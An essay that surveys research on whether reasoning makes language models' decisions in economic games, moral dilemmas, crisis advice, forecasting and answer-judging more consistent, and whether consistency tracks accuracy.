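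It could even do harm. Suppose an agent must choose between two ways of dividing some money. Option A gives the agent 10 and another person 2, while option B gives each of them 8. If the agent gives the other person's money a weight of w, A is worth 10 + 2w and B is worth 8 + 8w, so B is better when w is above 1/3. Suppose a business story leads the agent to use a weight of 0.2, and a story about friends leads it to use 0.5. A rough estimate of the difference between A and B has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and a careful estimate cuts that to 0.2.

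| Story | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | Picks B after a rough estimate | Picks B after a careful estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 34% | almost never |
| Friends | 0.5 | 11 | 12 | 69% | almost always |

Careful reasoning makes the choice under each story far more repeatable, but it widens the gap between the stories from 35 percentage points to nearly 100. If the problem had fixed the weight, this improvement would have led the agent to the same option under both stories.

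### Seven games in forty wordings

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of wording on seven economic decisions. They wrote a plain version of each and used ChatGPT to help write 40 alternatives with different stories but the same payoffs. In one version of the ultimatum game, the model shares a research grant with a collaborator, and in another it shares the advance for a co-authored book. The researchers drew the sums at random and asked the models either to reply with only their choice or to think step by step first.

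To measure how far behaviour carried over between wordings, they used a model's answers under several wordings to fit a formula that predicted its choices from the payoff numbers alone. They fitted a second formula to its answers under another wording, then applied both to new answers under that wording. If wording makes no difference, the two formulas should make nearly the same predictions.

The researchers sorted the predictions into up to 20 bands and paired each one with the choice the model actually made. Let P(a,b) be the share of cases in which the model chose a and the first formula's prediction fell in band b, and let Q(a,b) be the same share for the second formula. The total variation distance is

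½ Σ |P(a,b) − Q(a,b)|.

It is the share of cases one would have to move to turn the first set of pairs into the second. It is 0 if the two sets match and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Across four models, the average distance was 0.373 without reasoning and 0.326 with it. The effect varied greatly between games. The distances in the table are averages over answers with and without reasoning.

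| Game | What the model decides | Distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | Which of two strategies to play, given both players' payoffs | about 0.20 | −80% |
| Lottery | Which of two gambles to take | 0.05 | −63% |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a pool that grows and is then split four ways | 0.46 | −14% |
| Trust | How much to send a partner, who gets a multiple of it and may return some | 0.53 | −8% |
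| Beauty contest | Which number will be closest to a set multiple of the average guess | about 0.20 | −5% |
| Dictator | How much to give someone who has no say | 0.53 | +2% |
| Ultimatum | How much to offer someone who can reject the split and leave both with nothing | 0.48 | +21% |

Payoff tables account for about four-fifths of the average improvement. In the other six games, reasoning reduced the distance by only about 0.01 on average.

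The order of the games mostly fits the proposal. Reasoning helped most with payoff tables and lotteries, where the prompt gives the model quantities to compare. It helped little or did harm where the choice depends on how much to value someone else's money or on how other people will behave.

The public goods game shows that having a payoff to calculate isn't enough to produce the effect. The pool multiplies contributions by at most 2.5 and divides the total among four players, so each dollar returns at most 62.5 cents to the player who pays it in, but the group gains. A player should therefore contribute nothing to make the most money, or everything to make the most for the group. The models almost always mentioned the payoff numbers in their reasoning, yet 96 percent of responses also talked about fairness.

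In one version of the payoff tables, strategy A means keeping a café's prices high and strategy B means cutting them. The payoffs are random, so they can contradict what a reader would expect of a price war. A model that answers quickly may follow that expectation, but one that calculates its answer from the table will not.

Dong and colleagues checked this by counting how often a model picked a strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. With random payoffs like these, a coin toss would succeed about 62.5 percent of the time. The models succeeded 64 to 85 percent of the time without reasoning and 73 to 94 percent with it. Without reasoning, the weakest model scored close to chance, so it barely used the payoff table.

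### What the distances can't show

The distances are less reliable for comparing one game with another. Suppose a model in the ultimatum game offers 50 percent of the sum under most wordings and 49 percent under one. The sums ranged from $50,000 to $200,000, so a band is roughly $3,750 wide and the two predictions differ by $1,250 on average, which would put about a third of the predictions in a different band. Nearly every offer is a different number of dollars, so these moves can't cancel out, and the distance would be about 0.33. In a game with two possible actions, most such moves would cancel out. The dictator, trust, ultimatum and public goods games may therefore have large distances partly because the model answers with a sum of money.

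The effect of wording looks smaller on a second measure. Predicting with a formula from other wordings, rather than the wording's own, increased the typical error by about 3 percent without reasoning and 1 percent with it. The games also rank differently on this measure, with payoff tables now among the three worst, alongside ultimatum and trust.

Comparing the same game with and without reasoning largely avoids this problem. The gain on payoff tables also appears in a separate check. When the researchers added which wording the model had read to their formula, the share of variation it explained rose by 18 percentage points without reasoning but by less than 2 with reasoning. The loss in the ultimatum game is less certain because it might reflect a very small change in offers.

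The effect of reasoning also varied by model. In the ultimatum game, it raised the distance by 74 percent for GPT-4.1-nano and 53 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but by less than 6 percent for Gemma-3-12B. In the trust game, it lowered the distance by 20 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and raised it by 38 percent for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the changes in behaviour may be reasonable. Dong and colleagues count the story as irrelevant because it doesn't change the monetary payoffs, but a fair-minded person might offer a co-author half of a book advance and divide a research grant by some other rule. An agent that cares about who earned what isn't making a mistake when it takes the story into account.

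The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the four was a reasoning model. The researchers did test one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on three of the games:

| Game | DeepSeek-R1 | Best of the other models, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| Payoff table | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Beauty contest | 0.129 | 0.161 |

DeepSeek-R1 picked an equilibrium strategy in 99.5 percent of payoff tables. Yet on two of the three games, a much smaller model told to think was slightly less sensitive to wording than DeepSeek-R1. Dong and colleagues did not run DeepSeek-R1 on the dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games, which would test whether a reasoning model still struggles when the goal is open.

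### When players' interests conflict

An older experiment separates having payoffs from having a single goal. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari in which models played four games, each presented either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. They read the results off published charts, so the figures are approximate. This is how often GPT-4, which had no built-in reasoning, cooperated:

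| Game | What the payoffs favour | Business | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting is better for each player, but both gain if both cooperate | 0% | 99% |
| Chicken | The best reply is the opposite of what the other player does | 0% | 99% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too | 82% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | Cooperating is best for each player and for both | 100% | 100% |

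The story made no difference in Prisoner's Delight, the only game where the same move always serves both self-interest and shared interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the arithmetic is just as easy, but the player has to decide whose payoff to maximise, and that decision depended on the story. LLaMa-2 behaved similarly, with a gap of 88 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 14 in Prisoner's Delight.

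GPT-3.5 was the least sensitive of the three models, with gaps of 17 to 24 points in all four games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that this steadiness isn't a sign of skill, because GPT-3.5 cooperated less than half the time even in Prisoner's Delight.

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, a comparison that includes reasoning, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine that every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die if they are in the minority. One wording opens by promising survival to anyone who chooses A. The other says that if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if most choose B, everyone will survive. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials under the first wording and 68.8 percent under the second.

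An exploratory analysis splits these results by whether the model had thinking on:

| Thinking | First wording | Second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 points |
| On | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 points |

The gap was a third as large with thinking on. However, the two rows cover different models, so training or capability could account for the difference. The percentages also count a refusal or an unfinished answer as not choosing B, and a limit of 1,000 tokens may have cut some reasoning short. These unusable answers can't explain the whole difference. Even if all of those to the second wording came from the models with thinking on, those models would have chosen B in only 47 percent of their usable answers.

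Choosing A guarantees survival under both wordings, so a model that calculates its own chances should choose A each time. If a model is instead maximizing the number of survivors, its best choice depends on what everyone else will do. If all the players read the same cooperative wording and most of them respond to it, B becomes a safer choice. Wording can therefore be a legitimate reason to choose differently in a game, even when the payoffs are the same.

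*GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a coordination game in which two players must choose the same option without communicating. The models succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Shuffling the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the first option listed is a sound strategy in this game if both players see the same list, and it fails only because shuffling gives them different lists. In most other problems, the same drop would simply be position bias.

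*GT-HarmBench* also found that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario moved models towards self-interested play. Stated payoffs can therefore affect which goal a model adopts as well as how accurately it pursues one. A prompt with a payoff table may produce steady choices partly because the model takes the table as a cue to maximise its own score.

There is little evidence from games with punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had models play a public goods game in which they could join a group that penalises players who don't contribute. In a second version, the players were members of a community investing in a local project. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more in this version, but still much less than the conversational model Llama-3.3-70B, which kept cooperating at a high rate. Neither model changed its basic approach, so reasoning wasn't necessary for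 consistency here. But the researchers ran the community version only once.

### Two studies of moral verdicts

Moral dilemmas usually give a model no payoff to maximise. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* asked five models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 dilemmas, including trolley problems, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model judged every dilemma three times with thinking on and three times with it off or at its minimum.

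Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Some of this is probably noise, because the three answers within a single setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Thinking rarely changed a verdict, but these figures don't measure whether it made verdicts more consistent with one another.

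Two smaller parts of the study address that. In one, five models judged two paraphrases of each of ten dilemmas. The two verdicts matched in 48 of 50 cases with thinking off and 46 with it on. In the other, the models judged three versions of each of another ten dilemmas, which differed in a person's nationality, race, religion or other characteristics. All three verdicts matched in 41 of 50 cases with thinking off and 45 with it on.

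Based on the second result, the study recommends thinking for uses where fairness matters. The improvement consists of four cases, two of them from DeepSeek-V3.1. Some versions also varied a person's criminal history or occupation, which may sometimes be relevant to the verdict.

Qwen3.5 used an average of 2,639 thinking tokens per answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only 33, so Claude's stability is almost no evidence about the effect of extended reasoning.

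Verdicts on everyday disputes were much less stable. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept each dispute the same and changed the instructions. Some prompts asked for the verdict first, others asked for the explanation first, and some moved the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put directions that apply to the whole conversation.

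On a sample of 1,200 texts, four reasoning models changed their verdicts in 19.4 percent of cases, ranging from 17.2 percent for o3-mini to 22.9 percent for QwQ-32B. Four models without extended reasoning had changed theirs in about 22 to 28 percent of cases, depending on which instructions the researchers compared. Reasoning may have made verdicts slightly more consistent, but the two groups contained different models.

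The studies look contradictory at first, with verdicts changing in 1 to 9 percent of cases in one and 17 to 23 percent in the other. Several differences between them could produce that gap:

| | *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | van Nuenen and Sachdeva |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Thinking, with the same prompt | The instructions, with thinking on throughout |
| Possible verdicts | Two | Five |
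| Dilemmas | Many classic examples | Personal quarrels |
| Models | Available in April 2026 | Mostly from early 2025 |

The number of possible verdicts greatly affects how often a model changes its verdict. A model in the Reddit study could say that the writer, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or that it needed more information. Only about half of the reasoning models' changes were between blaming the writer and clearing the writer. If that proportion holds for the whole sample, a yes-or-no verdict on the writer would have changed in about 10 percent of cases, close to the top of the other study's range.

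The choice of dilemmas also matters. Many of the classic examples appear in textbooks, so the models may have learned the usual answers. With thinking off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead sampled four verdicts equally, although more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. That verdict was also the most stable. Among the models without extended reasoning, it changed under at least one set of instructions 40.5 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for the other three verdicts. The sample therefore contained a larger share of difficult cases than the full collection.

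The way the story is altered also matters. In the models without extended reasoning, small edits such as an added remark about the weather changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question did, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. The ten paraphrases in the first study were closer to the small edits, so their small effect is unsurprising.

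Finally, the first study compared majority verdicts, which removes some random variation. The second doesn't report how often each reasoning model's answer changed when the same prompt was repeated, so some of the 19.4 percent may be random variation rather than an effect of the instructions.

The Reddit study suggests that rechecking fails to settle hard cases. The researchers marked passages in which a model tested its conclusion or considered another reading. The verdicts agreed 37.9 percent of the time when such passages appeared under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76.2 percent when they appeared under none. Different models tended to recheck the same disputes, so ambiguous disputes most likely cause both the rechecking and the disagreement. Hägele and colleagues' finding about long reasoning has the same weakness.

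### Reasoning about a fuller description

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran a better-controlled test of thinking in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They asked models whether to break a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, and then added one of three kinds of detail: the benefits of breaking the rule, a vivid description of the victims' suffering, or family members in place of strangers. They averaged over 60 answers per scenario, with both orders of the options and three forms of the question, so position bias and random variation had little influence.

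The researchers turned on reasoning in two models. The table shows how many percentage points each detail added to the chance of breaking the rule.

| Added detail | GPT-5.1, off | GPT-5.1, on | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 5.3 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Suffering | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Family | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Reasoning reduced the shift in five of the six comparisons, usually by very little. The reduction was larger for Qwen3-8B's response to stated benefits, because the model gave those benefits less weight when it reasoned. If the benefits had instead come up in its reasoning unprompted, so that stating them added less, reasoning should also have made it break the rule more often in the original scenario, but its choices there hardly changed.

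Many people think family ties and consequences should affect a moral choice, so these shifts aren't necessarily inconsistencies. The vivid descriptions come closest to an irrelevant change because they leave the outcome the same. Reasoning barely affected the models' response to them. Tak and colleagues found that emotion had a stronger effect with thinking on, but their prompts told the model itself to act afraid.

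### Threats and crises

Choices about war also require a model to weigh goals that no one has put on a common scale. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to advise states in 151 scenarios. They gave each model every prompt five times and shuffled the options each time, so disagreement among a model's answers reflects both random variation and position bias.

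| Decision | Options | All five answers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 5 | 43% |
| How strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme | 3 | 63% |
| Whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement | 2 | 65% |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | 2 | 99% |

The disagreements about escalation were often serious. For 24 percent of those prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 42 percent of them, and these prompts produced 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations. Having five options makes agreement harder, but combining them into three (no escalation, conventional force and nuclear force) raised the share of prompts with full agreement only to 53 percent.

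The benchmark doesn't show how much reasoning contributes, because Jensen and colleagues didn't run the same model with and without it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* notes that users can't completely switch off reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had the highest agreement on escalation, at 72 percent, but one model is too little evidence that reasoning raises agreement.

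The effects of wording are also hard to interpret. Adding two sentences about a risk to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. But a threat to a country's survival raises the stakes, so a consistent adviser could change its recommendation. A consistent adviser could also recommend different options to different countries. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of cases when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, but they often cited real policies, such as China's commitment not to use nuclear weapons first.

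The models almost always advised against seeking nuclear weapons, even though those prompts offered no payoff to calculate. This counts against a simple version of the proposal. The number of options can't be the reason, since the arms control questions also had two. Training may have given the models a firm rule against the spread of nuclear weapons, and such a rule can settle a choice as completely as arithmetic can. This fits Mikaelson and colleagues' suggestion that a model is consistent when the problem leads it to a single rule, whatever that rule is.

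A model's advice can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent advice on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

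## Whether a more consistent judgement is a more accurate one

When nobody knows the right answer, some researchers use consistency as evidence of accuracy, because an agent that contradicts itself less is probably making fewer mistakes. Others reply that a bias can be perfectly consistent, so extra reasoning could make an agent look more reliable only because it now makes the same mistake every time.

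### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose an agent gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60 percent chance of winning an election. A trader could sell the agent two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrat wins and one that pays $1 if the Republican wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because the candidates can't both win. Economists call a guaranteed profit like this arbitrage.

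*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q gains ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. In the election example, the trader can guarantee the most by moving both probabilities to 0.5. The trader then loses about 18 cents on the candidate who wins and gains about 22 cents on the one who loses, for a sure profit of about 4 cents.

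If an agent gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

An agent's probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to one. One measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could make when they don't, which penalises errors more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 miss the correct sum by 0.10, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair allows a profit of 1 cent and the second almost 6 cents.

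The researchers applied ten checks of this kind to forecasts by language models from 2024. They compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The table shows each measure's correlation with the Brier score. A positive number means forecasters with worse results on that measure also tended to be less accurate.

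| Measure | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Arbitrage profit, conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Arbitrage profit, an event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on MMLU, the general-knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Together, the checks predicted accuracy only a little better than a general-knowledge test did. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that much of the correlation could therefore arise because stronger models are better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions.

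The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps partly because evasive answers fail it. It requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both. An agent that says 50 percent to everything passes the negation check but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Reasoning didn't make these forecasts coherent. OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models at the time, but a bettor could have made at least 1 cent by betting against its forecasts on 52 to 58 percent of the pairs of a question and its negation. Potash found that two newer models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, still contradict themselves.

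Paleka and colleagues also tried using extra computation specifically to make forecasts consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, then used a program to replace its answers with the nearest set that allowed no arbitrage. For example, if the model gives an event a probability of 0.80 and its negation 0.40, the second answer implies a probability of 0.60 for the event, and the program changes the forecast to 0.71. This is more accurate than 0.80 if the true chance is 0.70, but less accurate if it is 0.85. The forecasts became more consistent on whichever check the program used, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

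### When a steadier judge is a better one

Models that act as judges, comparing or scoring other models' answers, provide more evidence about reasoning. Suppose a judge sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If its verdict changes with the order, one of its two verdicts is right, assuming there are no ties. Its accuracy is therefore

share right in both orders + ½ × share that changes with the order.

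Greater consistency makes the judge more accurate if more than half of the pairs whose verdict used to change with the order are now judged correctly in both orders, and less accurate if more than half are now judged wrongly in both.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models on 650 questions with six candidate answers each. Every model compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gave 30 verdicts per question. The researchers counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. If a true ranking exists, at least that many verdicts are wrong.

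On a harder set, where one model had written all six answers, an average of 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts had to change to make its ranking coherent, so at least 14 percent of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 8.9, or at least 30 percent. The true error rates could be higher, because a ranking can be coherent and still wrong.

Across the 13 models, this count had rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.88 with errors on two tests with known answers. The count mostly reflects sensitivity to order rather than circular preferences. Gemini's verdict changed with the order on a quarter of the hard pairs, which accounts for at least 3.75 of its 4.1 changes.

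Feng and colleagues then told the judges to give a verdict without explaining it first. Most became less consistent on the easier set. On the harder set, Qwen3-30B became 52 percent less consistent, while some stronger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. Written reasoning may help a weak judge notice a difference between two answers, but give a strong judge more grounds for choosing between answers that are nearly equal.

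Recent models show similarly mixed results. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell which of several instructions an answer follows, reasoning made judges more accurate, but its effect on their consistency varied by model and by type of inconsistency. *MCJudgeBench* explains that reasoning may change how judges settle borderline cases, correcting some verdicts while adding variation between attempts.

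The clearest evidence that reasoning can improve both consistency and accuracy comes from a small model. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B choose the better answer in each pair, with thinking off and on. The last column below combines their figures using the formula above. It is approximate because they measured consistency on a sample of the questions.

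| Type of question | Accuracy, off → on | Same verdict in both orders, off → on | Wrong in both orders, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95% → 96% | 95% → 95% | 3% → 2% |
| Difficult chat | 60% → 79% | 73% → 80% | 26% → 11% |
| Safety | 84% → 88% | 89% → 93% | 10% → 9% |
| Reasoning | 77% → 96% | 76% → 96% | 11% → 2% |

Thinking reduced both the errors that swapping the order of the answers can reveal and those it can't. Consistency improved most on reasoning problems, where the judge had something to work out.

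The researchers also added misleading cues, such as a claim that 90 percent of people preferred one answer, or a note that a human expert had written it. For these cues and for changes in answer order, average consistency ranged from 83 to 91 percent without thinking and from 91 to 94 percent with it. Consistency was lower when they padded the worse answer, at 74 percent without thinking and 83 percent with it.

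A written rubric sometimes helped more than thinking. On safety questions, a rubric raised accuracy to 95 percent, compared with 88 percent for thinking, but on reasoning problems it barely helped. This fits the earlier evidence that calculation settles a choice only once the agent knows what standard to apply. Feng and colleagues found that judges which wrote one rubric per question and reused it for every pair became about 16 percent less sensitive to order. However, a debate between several copies of Qwen3-4B more than doubled its inconsistency on the easier set.

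### Position bias in newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges, including models released up to March 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would then pick the first answer half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance between a judge's actual rate and 0.5. They predicted that three models with built-in reasoning would score below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

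Norman and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have less position bias than small, cheap ones. The evidence is weak, since only two of the other judges were more biased than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The results may reflect how these models were trained, but they can't show how reasoning affects position bias, because the researchers switched off built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable.

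The audit gives stronger evidence that a repeatable judge can be inaccurate. Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, it had the lowest accuracy of all 21 judges. Low position bias didn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-4o had about half the position bias of GPT-5.4, but it got 67 percent of JudgeBench questions right, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5.4.

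### Reasoning under social pressure

Larger reasoning models can still be swayed by what other people supposedly think. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two reasoning models with conversational models from the same families. They inserted a false claim that most people favoured a wrong answer and counted how many verdicts stayed the same. These are averages over four sets of human preferences and four sets of factual questions:

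| Conversational → reasoning model | Human preferences | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 66.5% → 76.5% | 80.5% → 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek-R1-70B | 60.8% → 67.3% | 75.8% → 60.8% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions, but this holds only for the full DeepSeek-R1. The smaller reasoning model changed its factual answers more often than the conversational model it came from. Even DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set of preferences fell from 73 to 37 percent when it was given the false majority claim.

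Another result shows that a changed verdict can be a correction. On the same set of preferences, attaching false claims of expert support to the wrong answers changed 21 percent of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, yet its accuracy rose from 68 to 81 percent. Each question had two options, so about 17 of those 21 percentage points must have been changes from a wrong answer to the right one. The researchers suggest that the claims may have prompted the model to check the answers more carefully.

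Reasoning also introduced a weakness. When the researchers placed a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers, the reasoning models became more likely to choose the second.

### Certainty that discards information

A judge's scores can also become more consistent because they no longer reflect its uncertainty. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and three smaller models score answers from 1 to 9, and recorded the probability each model gave to each score. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring, the typical spread of those probabilities shrank from about 10 to 4 percent of the scale.

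This narrower spread often made the judges less accurate. When the researchers used the average of the probabilities as the score, the judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3 percent of the time without an explanation and 72.7 percent with one. The researchers argue that a model that follows one line of reasoning discards its initial uncertainty. A slight preference for one answer can then become a tie.

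The narrower spread may not even mean that the judge would repeat its score, because the researchers measured it after a single explanation. Another attempt could produce a different explanation and a different score. None of the four judges was a reasoning model. Explanations generally did help the smaller judges when they chose between two answers instead of scoring them.

### Steadier preferences, worse judgements

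Social bias is a harder case for those who treat consistency as a sign of quality. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked open models questions without enough information to justify an answer, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. They asked each question in both orders and subtracted the probability of choosing one group from the probability of choosing the other. A gap of 0 means the model chose both equally often.

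Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in most direct comparisons. In scenarios where someone receives an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B's gap in favour of women rose from 0.24 to 0.77, so it chose the woman about 88 percent of the time, up from 62. On questions about gender stereotypes, the average gap in favour of the stereotype rose from 0.09 to 0.23 across ten models. Some models were also tested with 54 rewordings of the prompts, and their preferences varied less between wordings when they reasoned.

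Part of the increase may come from weaker position bias. A model that always picked the first person would choose Mary and James equally often once the researchers swapped the order, so its gap would be zero. If reasoning makes that model choose based on the people instead of their positions, a hidden preference can appear. Even so, the model's unjustified choices are harder to change by rewording the question. When the context contained enough information to answer, the models usually answered correctly, and direct comparison no longer increased the bias.

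Models often described their choices as random when the choices followed a pattern. In the advantage scenarios, when a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model described its choice as random with the two people presented in either order, it picked the same person both times in 87 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

Training can produce the same combination of stability and bias. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and then judged them against one another in pairs. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions, with thinking on throughout:

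| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the framing of a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picked the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but no better at questioning what a user told it. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may learn to build on any premise in the prompt. Adding four worked examples to the original model's prompt had a similar but larger effect. With those examples, the model's verdicts changed with the order only 2.1 percent of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

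The new stability didn't carry over to every task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its verdict changed with the arguments' order 38.5 percent of the time, up from 29.9 percent. The study covers one small model and one training run for each setup, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

In another comparison from the same study, however, greater consistency accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. A larger Gemma model and the original small one were about equally accurate on arguments where each gave the same verdict in both orders, at 80.4 and 78.5 percent. But the larger model left only 11 percent of pairs undecided, compared with 34 percent for the smaller one. Counting undecided pairs as half right, overall accuracy was about 77 percent for the larger model and 69 percent for the smaller one.

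### Which tests can expose a shared bias

A consistency test compares an agent's answers with one another, so it can expose a bias only if the bias makes those answers conflict. Suppose an agent adds 0.10 to the probability of every event. Its answers to two wordings of the same question are both 0.10 too high, so they still match. But its probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 1.20, which exposes the bias. If the agent instead adds 0.10 to one candidate's chances and subtracts 0.10 from the only rival's, it passes both checks.

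A preference for long answers is just as hard to detect. A judge with this preference picks the same answer when the order is swapped, and its choices can't form a circle because length itself ranks the answers. To expose the preference, a researcher has to lengthen an answer without improving it, as Jayarao and colleagues did. The table gives other examples.

| Bias | Tests it can pass | Test that can expose it |
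|---|---|---|
| Favouring the first option | Repeating the question | Swapping the order |
| Rating every event too likely | Repeating or rewording the question | Asking about the negation |
| Favouring long answers | Swapping the order, looking for circles | Padding one answer |
| Favouring a social group | Rewording, swapping the order | Comparing direct choices with separate judgements |
| Accepting a user's premise | Repeating, swapping the order | Changing or challenging the premise |
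| Holding false but coherent beliefs | Every consistency test | Checking against outcomes or an independent source |

In the hiring example, Marcuzzi and colleagues asked models whether the school should hire Mary and, separately, whether it should hire James. Most models treated the two almost equally. When the same models had to choose between them, they showed a clear preference. Each set of answers looks fairly consistent on its own, but the two sets are inconsistent with each other.

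The same method works on judges of written answers. Feng and colleagues checked whether the answer a judge rated higher when scoring each answer separately also won in a direct comparison. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this happened 68.5 percent of the time on the easier set and 32.5 percent on the harder one. Ties may explain some of the mismatch when answers are close, because a judge can give two answers the same score and still pick one when comparing them directly.

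Challenging a verdict can reveal weaknesses that repeating the question doesn't. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), judges gave stable verdicts when researchers repeated the question or asked again neutrally, but reversed many of them when challenged. Neither the judges' stated confidence nor their revised explanations showed which verdicts were vulnerable to a challenge. A reversal can be justified, since a good judge should respond to a good argument. The test is therefore most informative when the challenge contains no new evidence.

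Reading an agent's reasoning for contradictions may not help either. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes a model that was asked about a character in Green Day's song "21 Guns". The model linked the song to the wrong album, then built a plausible explanation on that mistake. Seeing reasoning like this made weaker judges accept more answers, and some accepted nearly all the answers to one set of school mathematics problems.

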